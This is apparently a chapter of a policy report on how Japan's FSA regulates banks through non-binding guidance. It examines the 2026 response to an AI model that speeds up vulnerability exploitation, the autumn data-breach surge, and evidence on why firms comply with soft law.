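If a rule specifies only the result a firm must achieve, the supervisor may not need to follow AI capability at all. Japan's technology-neutral laws already work partly this way. For example, the duty to verify a new customer's identity does not go out of date when a better model appears, and it leaves the choice of method to the bank, which knows its own systems best.

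Experience in other fields supports this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments have often controlled new technologies well when the way they cause harm was already familiar. Regulators may find a new engine hard to understand, for example, but they know what its exhaust does. Many of the risks of AI in banking are similarly familiar. A misquoted interest rate costs the customer the same whether an employee or an AI system misquotes it. The customer can complain, the bank can pay the money back, and the supervisor can count the complaints. For frequent, visible and reversible harm, the objection is right, and the supervisor can safely let AI capability advance faster than it updates its documents.

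However, the article adds that letting controls catch up later works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI.

Suppose a bank has a duty to keep its systems secure. It installs security updates within 30 days, and criminals usually need two months to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack. The bank has no break-ins. Then a new AI model cuts the two months to two days. The bank still has no break-ins, but criminals now have up to 28 days to exploit each flaw before the bank fixes it. A supervisor who looks only at outcomes may not notice the problem until there is a theft.

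The duty to be secure still applies, but the effort needed to meet it has changed. Someone has to know what attackers can now do to recognize that 30 days is too long to take to install an update. An outcome rule leaves that work to each bank, including small regional banks without specialists. Alternatively, the supervisor can monitor something that comes before the harm, such as how many days each bank takes to install an update. It then has to decide how many days are acceptable and revise that number as AI improves.

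## Japan's response to AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2026

In spring 2026 the FSA responded to a new AI model that could shorten the time criminals need to turn a software flaw into an attack. It held a meeting, set up the cyber working group and sent firms a request, all within seven weeks. In the autumn a wave of data breaches hit Japanese companies and public bodies, and the government began preparing changes to the law. These events are the hardest test of the Japanese approach so far, but the best-known figures on the breaches leave out financial firms.

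### Seven weeks in spring

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software that can let an attacker in. Anthropic did not release it generally, but first gave a limited group of companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could work on their defences before attackers had similar tools.

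柏村 (2026) argues in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか*, a report from the Dai-ichi Life group's research institute, that the main danger was speed. Finding a flaw, testing an attack on it and combining several flaws used to take a team of expert hackers, but a model like Mythos could make each step much faster. 柏村 cites the Bank of Spain, which reported, based on Anthropic's own information, that Mythos could find previously unknown flaws and link them into a single route of attack. The bank added that Mythos had not yet undergone enough independent testing.

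Banks worried about attackers and about their own workload. When someone finds a flaw in software, its maker issues an update, called a patch, to fix it. If AI models found hundreds of flaws in a few weeks, a bank would have to install hundreds of patches with the same staff, and criminals could study each patch to learn where the flaw had been.

In the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), held on 24 April, Katayama, who is also the minister for financial services, explained why finance was a special case. Financial firms' systems are closely connected and work in real time, so an attack on one firm could quickly disturb markets and damage confidence in other firms. Almost everyone in Japan also has a financial account, and those accounts are linked to public systems.

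Katayama had just come from a meeting that the FSA hosted for Bank of Japan governor Ueda, the heads of the three largest banks, the head of the stock exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office. The bankers said they had coped with constant attacks so far, but no bank could work out alone what Mythos would change. Katayama proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector, and everyone agreed immediately. She set no deadline, because another model might appear before the group had dealt with Mythos. She also doubted whether governments could restrict such models, since a future one might be as freely available as the Linux operating system.

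The working group first met on 14 May. According to the FSA's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026), the group's task was to give financial firms, technology suppliers and public bodies a common understanding of the threat and to consider responses. The FSA does not disclose the details of the group's discussions. The group compiled a list of measures, and on 22 May the FSA and the Bank of Japan asked financial firms to carry them out.

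| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | – | 0 |
| 24 April | Minister meets the central bank, banks and exchange | 17 | 17 |
| 14 May | Working group first meets | 20 | 37 |
| 22 May | FSA and Bank of Japan issue the request | 8 | 45 |
| About 22 June | The request's guideline of one month ends | 31 | 76 |

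Noticing, deciding and publishing therefore took 45 days in total, compared with 12 months between the two versions of the Discussion Paper. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, AI time horizons grow by roughly a third in 45 days (2^(45/110) ≈ 1.33) and tenfold in 12 months. By that rough measure, the request was still up to date when firms received it.

Dialogue with Japanese firms did little to speed up the first step. Anthropic had announced the model publicly, and finance ministers and central bankers were already discussing it at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund. None of the Forum's meetings had been about cybersecurity. When a reporter asked Katayama about the working group's scope, she acknowledged that broader discussions of AI and cyber defence may have been needed earlier, and said the authorities had mostly handled such matters case by case. Dialogue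 was more useful after the alarm was raised, when the FSA needed to know what banks and their suppliers could realistically do in a month.

### What the request covers

The FSA's *Request Regarding "Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions"* (2026) lists nine measures. The first is that chief executives should treat frontier AI as a company-wide priority and provide the money and staff. Most of the others cover the work a bank would do if it expected a large number of software patches.

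The bank first decides which services matter most, such as internet banking, because it cannot greatly expand its IT staff in a month. For the systems behind those services, it then installs overdue patches, closes unneeded network connections, removes surplus administrator accounts and replaces software that its maker no longer supports. It also records what software it runs, so that staff know at once whether a newly reported flaw affects the bank.

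The FSA also wants firms to consider moving staff from other IT projects to patching. Many firms pay outside companies to maintain their systems, and the FSA says they should check that the contract covers patching, including at night and on holidays. They should also check that the supplier has enough people to serve all its clients if they need the same patch at once. A small bank may share a handful of engineers with dozens of other clients, and the FSA tells firms to plan for that shortage.

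Firms usually decide which patches to install first using a standard score from 0 to 10 for how severe a flaw is. The FSA warns that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores, and that attack code may appear immediately after a flaw or patch becomes known. It therefore wants firms to consider both a flaw's score and how the flaw would affect their own services.

Banks normally test a patch before installing it, since a faulty one can stop cash machines or payments. The FSA suggests that firms consider testing less where the risk of an attack outweighs the risk of a breakdown, and it tells executives to expect more breakdowns if their firms do so. Where a firm cannot patch quickly, it can block known attacks before they reach the system, divide its network so that an intruder cannot move freely, and require stronger login checks for administrators.

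The most drastic measure is to shut down a service voluntarily. The FSA asks top executives to consider suspending priority services before an attack succeeds, and to settle the criteria and procedure in advance. For example, a bank might set a rule that it will close internet banking if criminals are exploiting a flaw in its login software and no patch exists. Such a rule makes it easier to act in a crisis. The decision would otherwise be difficult because customers would certainly lose access, while the attack might never come and nobody could prove afterwards that the shutdown had prevented anything.

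The last measure is for firms to share information, including through Financials ISAC Japan, where financial firms exchange news of cyber threats.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and the FSA presents it that way. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that nobody had yet established whether frontier AI could break into well-defended systems, and it refers firms to the cybersecurity guidelines it had already published. Those guidelines probably helped the FSA act so quickly, because it was asking firms to speed up and prioritise work it already expected of them.

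### Before the surge

The FSA followed up by encouraging firms to act. On the day of the request, Katayama promised in a second *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) that the agency would keep urging firms to respond swiftly, and said she expected Japanese financial firms to get access to Mythos. On 11 June the FSA raised the subject with the General Insurance Association of Japan, as the sixth of 13 items. It told insurers to get the basics in place first, then rethink their defences on the assumption that attackers would use AI. It also asked managers to provide budgets and staff. The record lists the FSA's points but has no figures on what insurers had done since May.

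On 18 May, the National Cybersecurity Office announced Project YATA-Shield, a set of measures for operators of critical infrastructure in general. This matters for comparisons between sectors, because finance was not the only one warned about AI that spring.

### The breaches of the autumn

Companies in Japan must report serious leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. In late October the Commission published *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), its first preliminary count of leaks caused by unauthorised access.

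| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. There have been 2,094 reports since April, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The reports covered about 260 million people. This total is roughly twice Japan's population because the Commission counts a person again for each incident.

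There were probably fewer attacks than reports, because when a contractor loses a client's data, both may report it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. Cases are also dated by when they were reported, so some of the October cases may have begun earlier. Still, double counting could explain a fivefold rise only if it had become far more common within weeks, so most of the increase is probably real.

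On 8 December, the research firm MM Research put the number of leaked records in the first 11 months of 2026 at 666 million, 13.4 times the total for all of 2025 (Jiji Press, *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan*, 2026). October and November accounted for 460 million of them. Arara, which delivers emails for other businesses, lost 81 million addresses.

It is uncertain how much of this was the work of AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" AI-assisted, since AI tools are very effective at finding and exploiting weak points. In October an expert told ITmedia NEWS, a Japanese technology site, that it would be stranger if the attackers were not using AI. That is a reasonable inference from the speed and number of the attacks, but it is not based on traces of a model found in the victims' systems. There is also no evidence that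 anyone used Mythos.

### The emergency package

The FSA sent another alert to financial firms on 9 October, the same day as a general warning from the National Cybersecurity Office. The FSA said its May 2026 request still mattered and asked firms to check their defences, including how they manage supplier risks and their plans for handling an incident, and to fix any weakness promptly.

The alert also addressed breaches at other companies, where some of the stolen files contained images of driving licences that criminals could use to open accounts in other people's names. From 1 April 2027, a binding rule will stop financial firms from verifying online customers by having them send images of their documents. Firms will in principle have to read the documents' electronic chips instead. The FSA asked them to switch as soon as possible. This soft-law request supplements the binding rule, since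 it may get some firms to switch before the deadline.

By then the problem extended well beyond finance. Prime Minister Takaichi held a first ministerial meeting on cybersecurity on 26 October. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she told ministers to quickly collect reports from victims in the industries they oversee, including those not classed as infrastructure, and pass them to the National Cybersecurity Office. She promised an emergency package by the following week.

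Ministers adopted it on 6 November, 11 days after the first meeting. It has four pillars:

- **Basic precautions, with the help of AI.** A team of expert hackers will test systems with mock attacks, and local governments will get help in using AI models to find their weak points.
- **Information and investigation.** The government wants more security companies, which see many attacks, to join a public-private council.
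- **Response to attacks.** New teams will warn companies at risk and help victims in the first hours.
- **Help for people whose data has leaked.** The government will quickly study ways for telecoms companies to limit access to certain websites.

The last idea could involve blocking sites that misuse stolen data. ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026) notes that this may conflict with Japan's constitutional guarantee of the secrecy of communications.

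The cabinet took about 10 billion yen from the budget reserve to begin the work. *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (Jxck, 2026) gives the finance ministry's breakdown: 4.1 billion yen for police equipment, 3.8 billion for the Digital Agency's systems and 2 billion for AI-assisted checks of important government systems. Almost all of this initial funding therefore went to the state's own defences and investigations. Banks themselves still had to pay for the work in the May request.

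Takaichi also gave ministers instructions that went beyond the package. The Prime Minister's Office records that she wanted operators of core infrastructure to report attacks to the government within a few hours if possible, and at least on the same day. She asked ministers to study how the National Cybersecurity Office could analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. She also told the responsible minister to study amending the cyber response law of 2025 so that the state could gather more information about attacks on Japan. That law had only just taken effect. On 1 October, little more than a month earlier, Japan had begun "active cyber defence", which allows the police and the Self-Defence Forces to disable servers used in attacks.

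### How many victims were financial firms

The Commission's figures do not show whether banks did well or badly during the surge, because they leave out reports that reach it through other ministries. The Commission names finance and telecommunications as examples, so if a bank lost customer data in October, its report is not among the 830. The real total must therefore be higher. MM Research's totals, as Jiji Press reported them, do not show how banks did either, because they are not broken down by industry.

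Individual cases show that financial firms were among the victims. Xinhua names Sony Life Insurance among several organisations that announced possible leaks on 28 October. The Korean article *국내만이 아니다…JP모건부터 日 미쓰비시UFJ까지 전 세계 금융권 줄줄이 해킹* (송, 2026) lists Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's largest banking group, among financial victims around the world. These press reports name too few firms to estimate how common such incidents were.

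Fraud in online share trading gives a better indication of a trend. The FSA publishes monthly figures on trades that criminals make after breaking into customers' securities accounts. 日本時事新聞's *証券口座の不正取引、10月は139件 前月の3件から急増、売却額は約48億円* (2026) reports that such trades rose from 3 in September to 139 in October, at ten firms. The criminals sold about 4.8 billion yen of securities, but this figure is not the customers' final loss.

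The rise came in the same month as the surge in breaches, and passwords stolen elsewhere may have helped the criminals. However, these figures had been above 100 only four months earlier, so they swing widely even without a general wave of attacks. The May request also barely covers what they measure, since a criminal with a customer's password can log in to a perfectly patched system. The FSA addressed that risk on 6 November by asking customers not to reuse passwords and to use phishing-resistant login methods.

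A proper count should be possible because financial firms' breach reports go through the FSA, which should already have most of the numbers. South Korea's authorities published theirs within weeks. By 3 November, 37 financial firms had reported 40 incidents, according to 도 (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*.

### Whether firms acted on the request

The FSA has described in detail what it wants firms to do, but neither its June record nor its October alert contains figures on how many had done it. In the alert, the FSA tells firms to look for weaknesses and fix them, but it does not tell them to report the results.

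The only outside evidence of how firms responded is a commercial launch. On 5 June, two weeks after the request, the security company BBSec began selling a package of services to help firms meet it, as クラウド Watch reported in *BBSec、「フロンティアAIによる脅威」を踏まえた金融庁・日銀の通達で金融機関に求められる対策の支援サービスを提供* (2026). BBSec evidently expected financial firms to take the request seriously enough to pay for help, but the launch is weak evidence that they did and does not show how many bought the services.

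The FSA could provide good evidence by publishing, in May and again in September, the share of banks whose maintenance contracts cover patching at night, or the median number of days between a patch's release and its installation on internet banking systems. In South Korea, for example, an inspection of 555 financial firms found 130 with shortcomings such as missing patches, as 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*. The FSA may have similar information from its ordinary supervision. If so, it could work out how long adoption took, but outsiders cannot.

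Firms had time to prepare for the surge of early October, which came about 100 days after the request's one-month guideline ended around 22 June. A bank that began promptly could have checked its contracts, closed unused connections and written rules for a shutdown well before the surge, though replacing old software can take longer.

It is also unclear how much the measures would have helped against the attacks that came. The working group had prepared for a large number of newly discovered flaws, but in the autumn many records leaked through contractors that held data for several clients. MM Research advised auditing those contractors and giving them as little data as possible. The May request covers suppliers, but mainly their capacity to install patches, and it includes no measure to reduce the customer data they hold. The FSA published a separate study of suppliers' cyber risks on 3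 April and added those risks to its October alert.

Basic precautions still mattered. ITmedia NEWS reported on 6 November that the government had found several cases in which victims' basic measures were inadequate. Overdue patches and weak administrator accounts were among the first things the FSA had told banks to fix.

### Whether finance did better than other sectors

If the FSA's count showed that banks had half as many breaches per company as retailers, dialogue might be the reason, but so might large banks' heavy spending on security, the inspections they were under long before Mythos, or the binding laws that already covered much of their work. Large banks are also more attractive targets, which would tend to raise their breach rate. Comparing banks with other infrastructure operators would not isolate the effect of dialogue either, because those operators had received the government's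 warning in May.

A comparison within finance would be more informative, because all licensed firms received the same request but differed in their contact with the FSA. If firms in the working group installed patches faster than similar firms outside it, and the gap opened only after May, dialogue would be a plausible cause. Even then, the group includes the largest banks, which might have moved faster anyway. The FSA would need figures from before and after the request for members and non-members of similar size.

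For now, there is no evidence that finance did better than other sectors, and none that it did worse.

### Quick dialogue and the turn to law

Supporters of the Japanese approach can fairly argue that it was faster than legislation. Firms had a detailed list of measures 45 days after the announcement of Mythos and more than four months before the surge. The cyber response law dates from 2025 and took effect only in autumn 2026. If the government had started work on a new statute in April, the statute would almost certainly not have been in force by October.

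But the FSA has legal powers over these firms, so even without new legislation it could in principle have used the same 45 days to prepare a binding order for at least some of the measures, such as a deadline for reviewing maintenance contracts. The cabinet needed only 11 days in the autumn to agree on a package and find the money for it. The spring episode therefore shows that the FSA can act quickly in an emergency, but not that it was quick because its request was non-binding.

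Critics can argue that officials turned to law after persuasion failed to prevent the attacks. Within six months of the request, the prime minister had asked for a study of amendments to the cyber law and for faster reports from infrastructure operators, and a government working group had outlined penalties for some providers of advanced AI.

The order of events fits that account, but much of the new law would give the state legal authority that dialogue with banks could not provide, such as the power to monitor traffic to private companies or disable a criminal's server. The surge also hit retailers, restaurants, an airline and a university, most of which the FSA does not supervise. In its own sector, the FSA continued to use soft law, responding to the surge by repeating its request and adding to it.

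Takaichi's goal for reporting attacks is stronger evidence for the critics. Dialogue is supposed to be especially good at getting information to the authorities early, yet she said the time needed to collect it had to fall sharply. The goal covers part of the financial sector, because some financial firms operate core infrastructure. But she did not say which industries had been slow, so banks may already have been reporting within hours.

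In what is still the clearest case of firms ignoring a non-binding request, unnamed businesses refused to cooperate with inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, but those inquiries were about AI, not cybersecurity.

Neither side can yet say what would have happened without the May request. Banks may have prevented breaches, which cannot be counted, if they largely followed it, but if they largely ignored it, the 45 days produced little more than a good document. The breach totals exclude banks, and even if they included them, they would not show whether the request worked, because they do not record what each firm had done beforehand.

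## Why firms follow guidance that does not bind them

Outsiders cannot tell how many banks followed the May 2026 request, so the third premise, that firms follow non-binding advice, must rest on other evidence.

A document has legal form if an authority can enforce it with a penalty, and practical force to the extent that the people it addresses change what they do. The two can differ widely. A speed limit on a road that police never visit has legal form but little force. A bank examiner's suggestion a week before an inspection has no legal form, but the bank will probably act on it.

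### Form and force in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on general-purpose AI in places with no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Brazil. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidelines, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. For each provision, they recorded both the legal status of the document and how strongly the provision was worded.

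Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil have more than half of those. Japan is one of ten jurisdictions with no binding provisions. Its 25 provisions are in four soft-law documents and a strategy. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, but the study excludes it because it covers only documents that deal specifically with general-purpose AI.

The Japanese government's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI creates no enforceable duty, yet the researchers classed all its provisions as mandatory in wording. An expert on Japan whom they interviewed offered the explanation that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". The expert's main example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The authorities issued it as guidance and did not name the supplier they had in mind, but the companies understood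 which one they meant.

This account comes from one anonymous interviewee, and the examples are from telecoms and government purchasing, not banking. The team interviewed experts on only three jurisdictions. They acknowledge that their method could not have found the pattern without the interview, because they recorded what documents require, not what anyone did.

Evidence from other countries in the study is mixed. In Chile, industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a reviewer reported that the central bank's guidance on AI works like binding law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Canada, by contrast, an expert thought the voluntary AI code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

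The study's findings on finance are more relevant to the FSA. The study includes five financial documents, from the Emirates, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India. All are soft law, but the researchers classed 15 of their 21 provisions as "enforceable soft law", and these make up over a quarter of all such provisions in the study. None of the 15 came from the Indian document, which was written by an advisory committee rather than the supervisor.

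Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to the regulator's existing relationship with the firms. The regulator already has them on its register and talks to them routinely, so a firm that disregards the guidance can expect the regulator to raise it at the next meeting. This is plausible, but their figures do not test it, because they classed a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it had enforcement powers, whether or not any firm complied. The five documents also include none of the FSA's papers, although the FSA has the same kind of relationship with its firms.

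### What the FSA can do to a firm that ignores it

The Banking Act lets the FSA demand a report from a bank, send inspectors, order the bank to improve its business, suspend that business or withdraw its licence. Other statutes give the FSA similar powers over securities firms and insurers.

The FSA usually starts with a conversation. If a bank's answers about its computer security are unconvincing, the FSA can demand a formal report, and filing a false one is a crime. If the report or an inspection reveals serious weaknesses, the FSA can issue a business improvement order, which normally requires the bank to submit a plan and report on its progress. The FSA generally publishes these orders, so customers and investors learn of the problem.

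The FSA has used these powers against the largest banks. In 2004 it filed a criminal complaint against UFJ Bank, whose staff had hidden loan documents from inspectors. In 2021, after repeated system failures at Mizuho, it ordered the group to review its plans for system work and later to improve its management. Banks that receive the FSA's advice about their computers today know that it can also issue orders about them.

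| What the FSA issues | Example | What can follow if a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | AI Discussion Paper | No penalty, though the subject may come up in dialogue |
| Request | May 2026 request on cyber threats | Questions from supervisors, who may then look at the underlying weakness |
| Supervisory guidelines | Standards for login security at online brokers | A demand for a report and, if the problem is serious, an order |
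| Business improvement order | Orders to Mizuho in 2021 | Suspension of business or, in the last resort, loss of the licence |

The powers matter less for the Discussion Paper than for the other documents, because the FSA has said that the paper does not set out what its supervisors will check. A bank that skipped one of the suggested chatbot safeguards would not be in trouble for that alone. But if the chatbot then misled customers, the bank might have to explain why it had not taken a precaution that its supervisor had published.

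### The limits on administrative guidance

Scholars have long disagreed about why Japanese companies comply with administrative guidance. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson described it as a tool of a powerful trade ministry that also controlled things companies needed. The legal scholar John Haley, by contrast, argued in *Authority without Power* (1991) that Japanese officials relied on guidance because their formal enforcement powers were weak, so they had to bargain for consent.

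A dispute from 1965 fits Johnson's account. The trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metals refused. The ministry then threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, which Sumitomo needed to make steel, and the company eventually gave way. Compliance was formally voluntary, but the ministry enforced its request with a power parliament had granted for another purpose.

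The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 was meant to stop this. It says that administrative guidance works only through the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and it forbids officials to treat anyone worse for refusing. An authority that cannot or does not intend to use its licensing powers in a case must not hint at them to force compliance. Officials must state the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it, and in most cases must put it in writing if the recipient asks.

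The FSA therefore cannot lawfully punish a bank just for declining the May 2026 request. But it can inspect the bank's systems and order improvements if they are badly run, in which case the legal ground would be the bad systems, not the refusal. The Act protects a bank that declines the advice but is secure by some other means, and offers much less protection if the bank is insecure, which is arguably how it should be.

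A bank's managers may find it hard to tell the two grounds apart. If they refuse a request, they cannot be sure that the next inspection won't be stricter as a result. Few will want to take that risk, and a bank that quietly complies never brings the case that would show where the limit lies.

However, firms do not always follow guidance, even when the regulator has formal powers over them. In December 1989 the Ministry of Finance, which then licensed and supervised securities firms, told them in a circular to stop compensating favoured clients for investment losses. In 1991 it emerged that major firms had continued to do so, and Parliament banned the practice that year. The firms had a strong commercial reason to keep their best clients happy, and evidently did not expect the ministry to do much if they ignored the circular.

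### Reputation, purchasing and repeated dealings

Firms also comply for reasons that have little to do with penalties. One is reputation, especially in banking, where customers can move their money. If a bank loses data through a flaw that the FSA had publicly asked firms to fix, its executives will find it hard to blame bad luck. The FSA reinforced this pressure in April 2026, when it asked securities firms to recognise that management is responsible for security measures. That makes it harder for executives to leave security to the IT department.

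Government purchasing also gives force to soft law. Under the 2026 guideline that Schwab and colleagues examined, ministries buying generative AI use check sheets that cover testing, and they verify a system before release and after major model updates. Suppliers are free to ignore the guideline, but those that do will not get the contract. This has little influence on banks, which rarely sell AI to the government, but it may influence their technology suppliers. A bank can do something similar by writing the FSA's expectations into its own contracts.

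The most important of these reasons is probably that firms and the FSA deal with each other all the time. Japanese banks routinely receive joint requests from the authorities. On 22 April 2026, the government applied the Disaster Relief Act after a wildfire in Ōtsuchi, and the next day the regional finance bureau and the Bank of Japan asked financial institutions to take special measures for the victims. The FSA told an association of small cooperative banks about this request at a meeting that week. It also asked the banks to watch how the crisis in the Middle East affected their customers' suppliers, and to support businesses short of cash. Another FSA publication records similar joint requests after snow, fires and a road collapse in five prefectures in 2025.

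A bank that cooperates with such requests builds goodwill with officials whose help it may need later, for instance when it needs an unclear rule interpreted quickly. If it refuses, it still has to meet the same officials again in a few weeks. But frequent requests may make each one easier to overlook, and a small bank with few staff cannot treat them all as urgent.

Firms and observers often treat non-binding guidance almost as a command. The magazine Global Finance called the May 2026 request a "joint emergency directive". JBA, the bankers' association, distanced itself from uniform binding requirements and "overly prescriptive supervisory expectations" in the same sentence of its comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Its concern about detailed expectations suggests that banks do not feel free to ignore them.

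### From checklists to dialogue

Japanese banks followed the non-binding Financial Inspection Manual so closely that the FSA abolished it. The manual dated from 1999, when banks were still hiding bad loans from the collapse of the 1980s property boom. It was a handbook for inspectors, with long lists of points to check, including how a bank should classify its loans and how much it should set aside against losses.

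The manual did not legally bind banks, but they knew inspectors would use it, so they built their own rules around it. This helped clean up the bad loans, but it also led banks to prefer whatever was easy to defend in an inspection. A loan to a promising company without collateral needed much more explanation than a loan to a dull company secured by land.

In 2018 the FSA set out a new policy, titled in English *JFSA's supervisory approaches: Replacing checklists with engagement*. It wanted supervisors to spend less time on past compliance with formal rules and more on whether a bank's business was sound and would remain so. It closed its separate Inspection Bureau that year and abolished the manual in 2019. An FSA timeline from July 2026 lists the abolition among the agency's efforts to promote lending based on a business's prospects. According to the timeline, the FSA also amended its supervisory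 guidelines in 2019 to let banks decide how often to rotate staff. Regular rotation makes fraud harder to hide, but it can also move a loan officer just as they start to understand a customer's business.

The change altered how the FSA uses its powers but did not remove them, so supervisors who talk to banks about AI can still supervise those banks on site. An FSA report from July 2026 has a section on off-site and on-site supervision of governance at deposit-taking institutions. In the same report, the FSA promises to monitor closely how firms manage their lending to overseas funds, including their stress tests.

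The manual is good evidence for the third premise, because it led banks to change how they lent even though it was not addressed to them. But it had this effect because inspectors used it and the FSA could act on their findings.

### The hijacked securities accounts

A good recent example of a request becoming a requirement began in early 2025, when criminals started taking over online securities accounts on a large scale. Many used phishing, in which a fake email or website tricks a customer into revealing a password. They could not easily withdraw money to their own bank accounts, so they used the victims' accounts to manipulate share prices. A criminal would buy a thinly traded share, then use the stolen accounts to sell the customers' holdings and buy the same share. Once these purchases had pushed up the price, the criminal sold their own stake, and the victims were left with shares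 that soon fell again.

The FSA initially counted 39 fraudulent trades for January 2025, 687 for March and 2,746 for April. Fraudulent sales and purchases from January to April totaled around 300 billion yen. This is the value of the trades, not the customers' losses, since most victims still held shares of some value.

Firms first acted by agreement. In late April, dozens committed through the Japan Securities Dealers Association to require multi-factor authentication at login. In May, ten large firms said they would compensate victims to some extent, although their terms of service generally excluded such compensation. After that, a hijacked account could cost both the firm and the customer money.

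Ordinary multi-factor authentication turned out to be too weak. If the second factor is a code sent to the customer's phone, attackers can collect it through a fake website and use it on the real one within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys avoid this because the customer's phone or computer holds a secret cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website, so the customer has no code to type into a fake one.

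In October 2025 the FSA amended its supervisory guidelines to call for phishing-resistant methods for important operations such as logging in and withdrawing money, and the association revised its own guidelines to match. The FSA's record of its meeting with the association on 14 April 2026 states that "mandatory phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication is requested" by the end of June. The new login would be compulsory for customers, but the FSA was formally only asking firms to introduce it. No new statute was involved, but a firm that refused would have been departing from the supervisory guidelines during a crime wave.

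The request made an exception for customers who had unavoidable reasons for using another method. Firms were to protect these customers with better detection of suspicious activity and extra login checks. The FSA also wanted firms to tell customers when the change would happen and encourage them to switch early.

Even after rebounding in October 2026, fraudulent trades were about 95% below the first count for April 2025. New login methods may not explain the whole drop, because customers had also become more wary, firms had added other checks, and the criminals may have moved to easier targets. The October rebound came after the June deadline, and in November the FSA was still asking customers to use phishing-resistant methods, which suggests that some were not yet using them.

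The case also shows that much of the delay in responding can come after guidance is published, even when supervisory powers back it. The surge peaked in April 2025, and the deadline for the stronger login was 14 months later. The FSA took about six of those months to amend its guidelines, and firms then had more than eight to build the systems and move millions of customers over.

### What the Bank of Japan's surveys show

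Evidence on AI itself comes mainly from the Bank of Japan's surveys. In August 2026 the bank published a report on how financial institutions use generative AI and manage its risks. *Financial AI in-house*, a column by Yokota (2026) for the Institute for Social Vision Design, gives the main figures, which come from 150 institutions and are much higher than those in the bank's 2024 survey.

| Share of institutions | April–May 2024 | 2026 survey |
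|---|---|---|
| Using generative AI | About 30% | 79.3% |
| Running trials only | About 30% | 11.3% |
| Neither | About 40% | 9.4% |

Over two years, most of the experiments turned into regular use. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* reports that most respondents found the technology usable but thought it needed improvement in all areas.

According to Yokota, the 2026 survey found that institutions were still cautious about showing AI output directly to customers, as distinct from using AI for internal tasks such as drafting and transcription. The FSA had found the same caution in autumn 2024, so its encouragement since then seems to have had only a limited effect on this point.

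Some firms had internal rules on AI before the FSA issued guidance on it. In its 2024 survey, the FSA found that some firms made employees apply for permission to use generative AI, some restricted it to head-office staff, and others set different limits for different tools. The firms had devised these controls themselves or adapted them from existing rules on IT and customer data.

The overall percentages are less informative about small firms. They give a banking group with tens of thousands of employees the same weight as a local lender with a few hundred, and "using generative AI" can mean anything from a company-wide system to one department's transcription tool.

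The growth in AI use is weak evidence that dialogue works. The FSA urged firms to adopt AI, but Japanese banks would almost certainly have adopted much of it without any encouragement. Most institutions were already using or testing generative AI some ten months before the first Discussion Paper. They also had commercial reasons to continue, such as the better efficiency and customer experience that the FSA itself cites as benefits of the new uses. The trend is also worldwide. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) from CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes AI as rapidly becoming a central part of the global financial system.

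Firms also influence the FSA. They were already using or planning the safeguards in version 1.1, so a new survey that found those safeguards in place would not show that firms had followed the FSA's advice.

A better test would use a measure that firms would not have chosen themselves, such as a costly check that slows down a popular service. The securities case is closer to this than the AI surveys are, because stronger logins are expensive and annoy customers. But those firms also had their own reason to strengthen logins, since they had started paying compensation and wanted the fraud to stop.

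### Whether it would work without the powers

The evidence suggests that the Japanese approach works in finance largely because supervisors also have binding powers. The clearest examples of firms changing costly or established practices involved the inspection manual and the new login rules, both of which supervisors could follow up with inspections and orders. The record is worse where authorities have lacked such powers. Some businesses refused to cooperate with inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties, and the companies that matter most have not joined Canada's voluntary code.

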